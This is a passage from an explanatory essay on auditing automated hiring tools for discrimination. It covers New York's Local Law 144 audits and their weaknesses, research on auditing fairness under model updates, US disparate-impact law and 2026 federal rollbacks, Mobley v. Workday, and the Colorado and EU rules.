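The 53% could be consistent with an earlier search by Wright and colleagues, who found that 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8. Their 13 reports contained 386 ratios, about 30 each, so a few low ones could be spread over many reports. The law also doesn't require a significance test, so some of the low ratios reported will be due to chance. If a fair tool selects half of all applicants, it has a 13% chance of selecting fewer than 8 from a group of 20. The group's impact ratio would then be below 0.8 if a much larger group's rate is 50%.

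Missing data make the ratios much less certain. Suppose an employer selects 250 of 500 applicants from group A and 90 of 200 from group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 300 applicants don't state their race. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the extremes by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to one group and that the tool either rejected or selected all of them. If they all belong to group B, its selection rate could be anywhere from 18% (90 of 500) to 78% (390 of 500). With A's rate still at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.56.

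By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8, though the assumption behind it is very unlikely to hold. When the researchers instead divided the applicants with no recorded group in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. They recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate for these applicants. If the employer in the example had selected 150 of the 300, the range would narrow to between 0.51 and 1.37.

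Audits of HireVue's hiring tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some of their figures. The audits may use data pooled from several employers, which the law allows, but an applicant to one of these companies can't tell how much of the audit concerns that company.

### Employers who publish nothing

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not be covered by the law, so the difference does not show how many companies are breaking it.

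For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice to candidates. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no automated hiring tool, or has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. An employer with bad results has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the published audits may be more favourable than audits of other employers' tools would be.

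The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years, which is unsurprising, since few rejected applicants know that software was involved. Some complaints may also never have reached the department, since the city's hotline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

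### How a tool can pass and still fail people

Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them, as it did in the official audit of pymetrics. The scoring rate is also a problem because few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. For example, an employer with 500 applicants from each of two groups might interview only the top 50.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
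|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 260 of 500 | 240 of 500 | 0.92 |
| Interviewed | 40 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 0.25 |

The employer would publish the first ratio, although the second describes what happened to the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, which would reveal the difference between the two.

Test data can have no connection to real applicants. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in another the test data produced equal selection rates for every group. Random scores usually give impact ratios close to 1 if the groups are large enough, but they contain no information about the tool.

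A tool that scored people at random would also pass a Local Law 144 audit. The law doesn't require anyone to check whether high scorers do the job better than low scorers, so an audit can't find a bad label or an error that harms every group equally. It can't find unequal error rates either, because the auditor never learns who was qualified.

The law also doesn't specify what an auditor may examine. Auditors interviewed for an earlier study said they had serious trouble getting the data they needed. Some auditors elsewhere get only "black-box" access, which lets them see a system's inputs and outputs. With more access, they could examine its parts separately. A vendor can provide this without handing over its model by letting the auditor run tests remotely. For the errors in this field, though, access to a model's internal numbers probably matters less than access to the training labels,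 the employers' cut-offs and the later performance of people the tool scored.

Companies sometimes claimed far more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently omitted both the number of applicants in each group and the amount of missing data. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

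### Auditing a model that will change

An audit under Local Law 144 is valid for a year, but a vendor may retrain its model the week after the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023, only 13 of which had a counterpart for 2024. Without version numbers, it was hard to tell whether a tool had changed between the two reports.

One way to keep an audit valid after the model is updated is to forbid the owner to change the model's answers on the audited cases. But if there are enough cases for this to work, the owner can hardly change the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, look for a less restrictive approach. The auditor receives a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions, and the owner discloses a set of models it might switch to, such as all models of a certain type. The auditor doesn't need to know how the current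 model works.

Ajarra and Basu concentrate on the difference between two groups' selection rates. They distinguish two tasks:

- In a weak audit, the auditor estimates the current gap and finds one permitted replacement whose gap is as close to it as possible.
- In a strong audit, the auditor finds all the permitted replacements with the same gap. The owner could then switch to any of them without changing the audited result.

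If the set of possible replacements is finite, both tasks are possible with a large enough sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 3,500 people per group are enough for a 95% chance of estimating a single model's gap to within 5 percentage points. A single sample of about 14,600 per group is enough to do this for a million possible models at once, because the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

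Infinite sets of models are harder to audit. Ajarra and Basu measure the difficulty of a weak audit with the "SP dimension", which describes how freely the gap between groups can vary across the possible models. If the set can fit any pattern of decisions on samples of any size, a strong audit is impossible, and for some such sets a weak one is too. An owner who reserves the right to switch to any model therefore can't get a lasting certificate.

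The result depends on the owner truthfully disclosing the possible updates, which New York does not require. It also assumes that the sample represents the people the model will judge. If the applicants change, the gap can change even if the model stays the same. A replacement model with the same gap can also make very different decisions. For example, a model that selects the best 50% of group A and the best 40% of group B has the same gap as one that selects those shares at random. The method can be extended to other properties, including the overall error rate, but the auditor then needs to know the right answers.

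### Disparate impact in the United States

Under federal law, unlike Local Law 144, the legality of a hiring test can depend on whether it measures anything the job requires. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to an employer that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court ruled that they were unlawful even without intent to discriminate.

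Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. A case that gets far enough has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes unequal results.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less disparity.

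The first step can expose unequal selection rates in a particular job. The second can expose a bad label, because an employer that has to defend a score needs evidence that it predicts good work. The third resembles what Obermeyer and colleagues did when they trained the same health care model on a better label. However, the worker has to sue first, and the law does not cover errors that affect all groups equally.

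Federal agencies have turned against this approach. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which declares the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional.

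The opinion argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear being sued over unequal results will make race-based decisions to avoid those results. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this was itself unlawful discrimination.

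The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. It sets three limits:

- Employers need to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the job.
- Workers must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
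- Workers must also identify an alternative that causes less disparity and works equally well, taking cost into account.

The first limit matters most for detecting errors. Suppose an employer wants productive workers but trains its model to predict who will stay longest. Staying in a job has a plausible connection to doing it well, so the employer could probably defend the model without checking whether high scorers are more productive. A validation study, which tests whether a selection procedure is related to the job, could have shown that length of stay was a poor measure of productivity. The opinion also calls the EEOC's rules on these studies unlawful.

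Under the third limit, workers would often lose for lack of data. To prove that another model works equally well, they need to know how applicants would have performed on the job, but the employer usually knows this only for the people it hired.

The Justice Department said the opinion would let businesses hire on performance. Former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on 1 July that it was legally flawed. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary of the dispute, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they point out that Title VII also forbids practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, regardless of motive. They add that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and ignores how the majority reconciled the two kinds of discrimination.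 The majority allowed an employer to act on race to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it had strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable.

The Justice Department has a reasonable concern about incentives. A vendor that adjusts its model until every impact ratio is above 0.8 may be correcting an error or making the model worse just to raise the ratios. But the opinion gives employers little guidance on how to distinguish the two. It treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance, yet its third limit implies that an employer should adopt an equally good practice with less disparity. An employer that finds such a practice by comparing racial outcomes could be criticised whether or not it adopts it.

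Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that existing civil rights law is one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable for automated hiring. This seems right for the United States as a whole, since no federal law requires an audit like New York's.

The opinion does not change Title VII or bind the courts. Husch Blackwell notes that workers can still sue privately and that state and local agencies can enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter. The firm advises employers to keep checking that their selection methods are job-related.

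### The end of the federal four-fifths rule

On 8 December 2026, the EEOC's commissioners acted on the opinion, voting 2–1 to withdraw the four-fifths rule and the other standards for hiring tests in the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) confirms that the agency approved a final rule. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported a projected effective date in January 2027. It also quoted the EEOC as saying the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, although the federal personnel office, OPM, had already removed references to them from its hiring rules.

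Disparate-impact liability remains, so a worker can still use selection rates as evidence. Losing the four-fifths rule may encourage better statistics, because the rule works poorly without a significance test. But the same guidelines set out how employers could show that a test with unequal results was related to the job, and that guidance is harder to replace.

On the same day, the EEOC voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the agency had used these data since 1966 to decide which employers to investigate. The chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that the data encouraged companies to discriminate against white people and men. She also says the EEOC can still demand records when it investigates. Kalpana Kotagal, who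 voted against the change, said that erasing data would make discrimination "harder to prove".

The reports covered employees, so they could not show how many applicants a tool had rejected. But investigators could use them to identify companies that employed surprisingly few people from some group, which gave them a reason to ask for the applicant data. The change also leaves an issue unresolved in New York, where Local Law 144 defines its racial and ethnic categories by reference to the federal report.

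### Mobley v. Workday

A private lawsuit may reveal more about hiring software than published audits do. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies using Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

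Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, since the employers had allegedly given its software part of the hiring decision. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software was biased, and Workday denies that it is.

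A hundred rejections don't establish bias either, since a weak candidate could be rejected as often. The evidence that matters is in Workday's records. If the plaintiffs get access to them, experts could compare selection rates by age, separate the results by employer and job, and check whether the same people were rejected everywhere they applied. They might also be able to run matched applications through the software. Local Law 144 does not require an audit by age. The Justice Department's opinion concerns Title VII, but the age claim rests on a separate statute.

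### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on discrimination by AI systems. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems in hiring, lending, health care and other areas to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Users would also have had to assess their systems regularly. Companies could hardly have complied without comparing outcomes between groups, so the law could have exposed unequal selection rates and perhaps some of their causes.

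After delaying the act, the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to a company's decisions, but the company no longer has to look for disparities before somebody complains. This matters because a rejected applicant sees only her own result, so she can't detect a pattern across thousands of applicants.

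### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires checks for a wider range of errors. It classes systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions. Their developers must examine training data for bias and gaps, and test the system's accuracy. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also guard against feedback loops like the one in predictive policing. The people who oversee the system must be able to override it and know about the tendency to rely on it too much.

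These duties could reveal several errors that a New York audit misses, including a training set with too few people from one group. They are less certain to expose a bad label. A developer who tested the health care algorithm only against costs would have found nothing wrong.

None of this is compulsory yet. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, most developers of hiring, credit and benefits systems will check their own compliance, without an outside auditor. A substantial change to a system will require a new assessment, unless the developer planned and documented the change in advance. This rule partly addresses the problem that Ajarra and Basu study.

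The act also lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Age and sex are not legally sensitive data, so the exception matters mainly for disparities by race, religion or disability. Developers that don't already have this information may still have to ask people for it or infer it.

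The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt's averaging was such a rule. The EU's data protection law covers automated decisions of any kind, as the SCHUFA case showed for credit scores, and gives people a right to contest many of them. But the person with the wrong debt has to act first, and may not know how the office calculated it.
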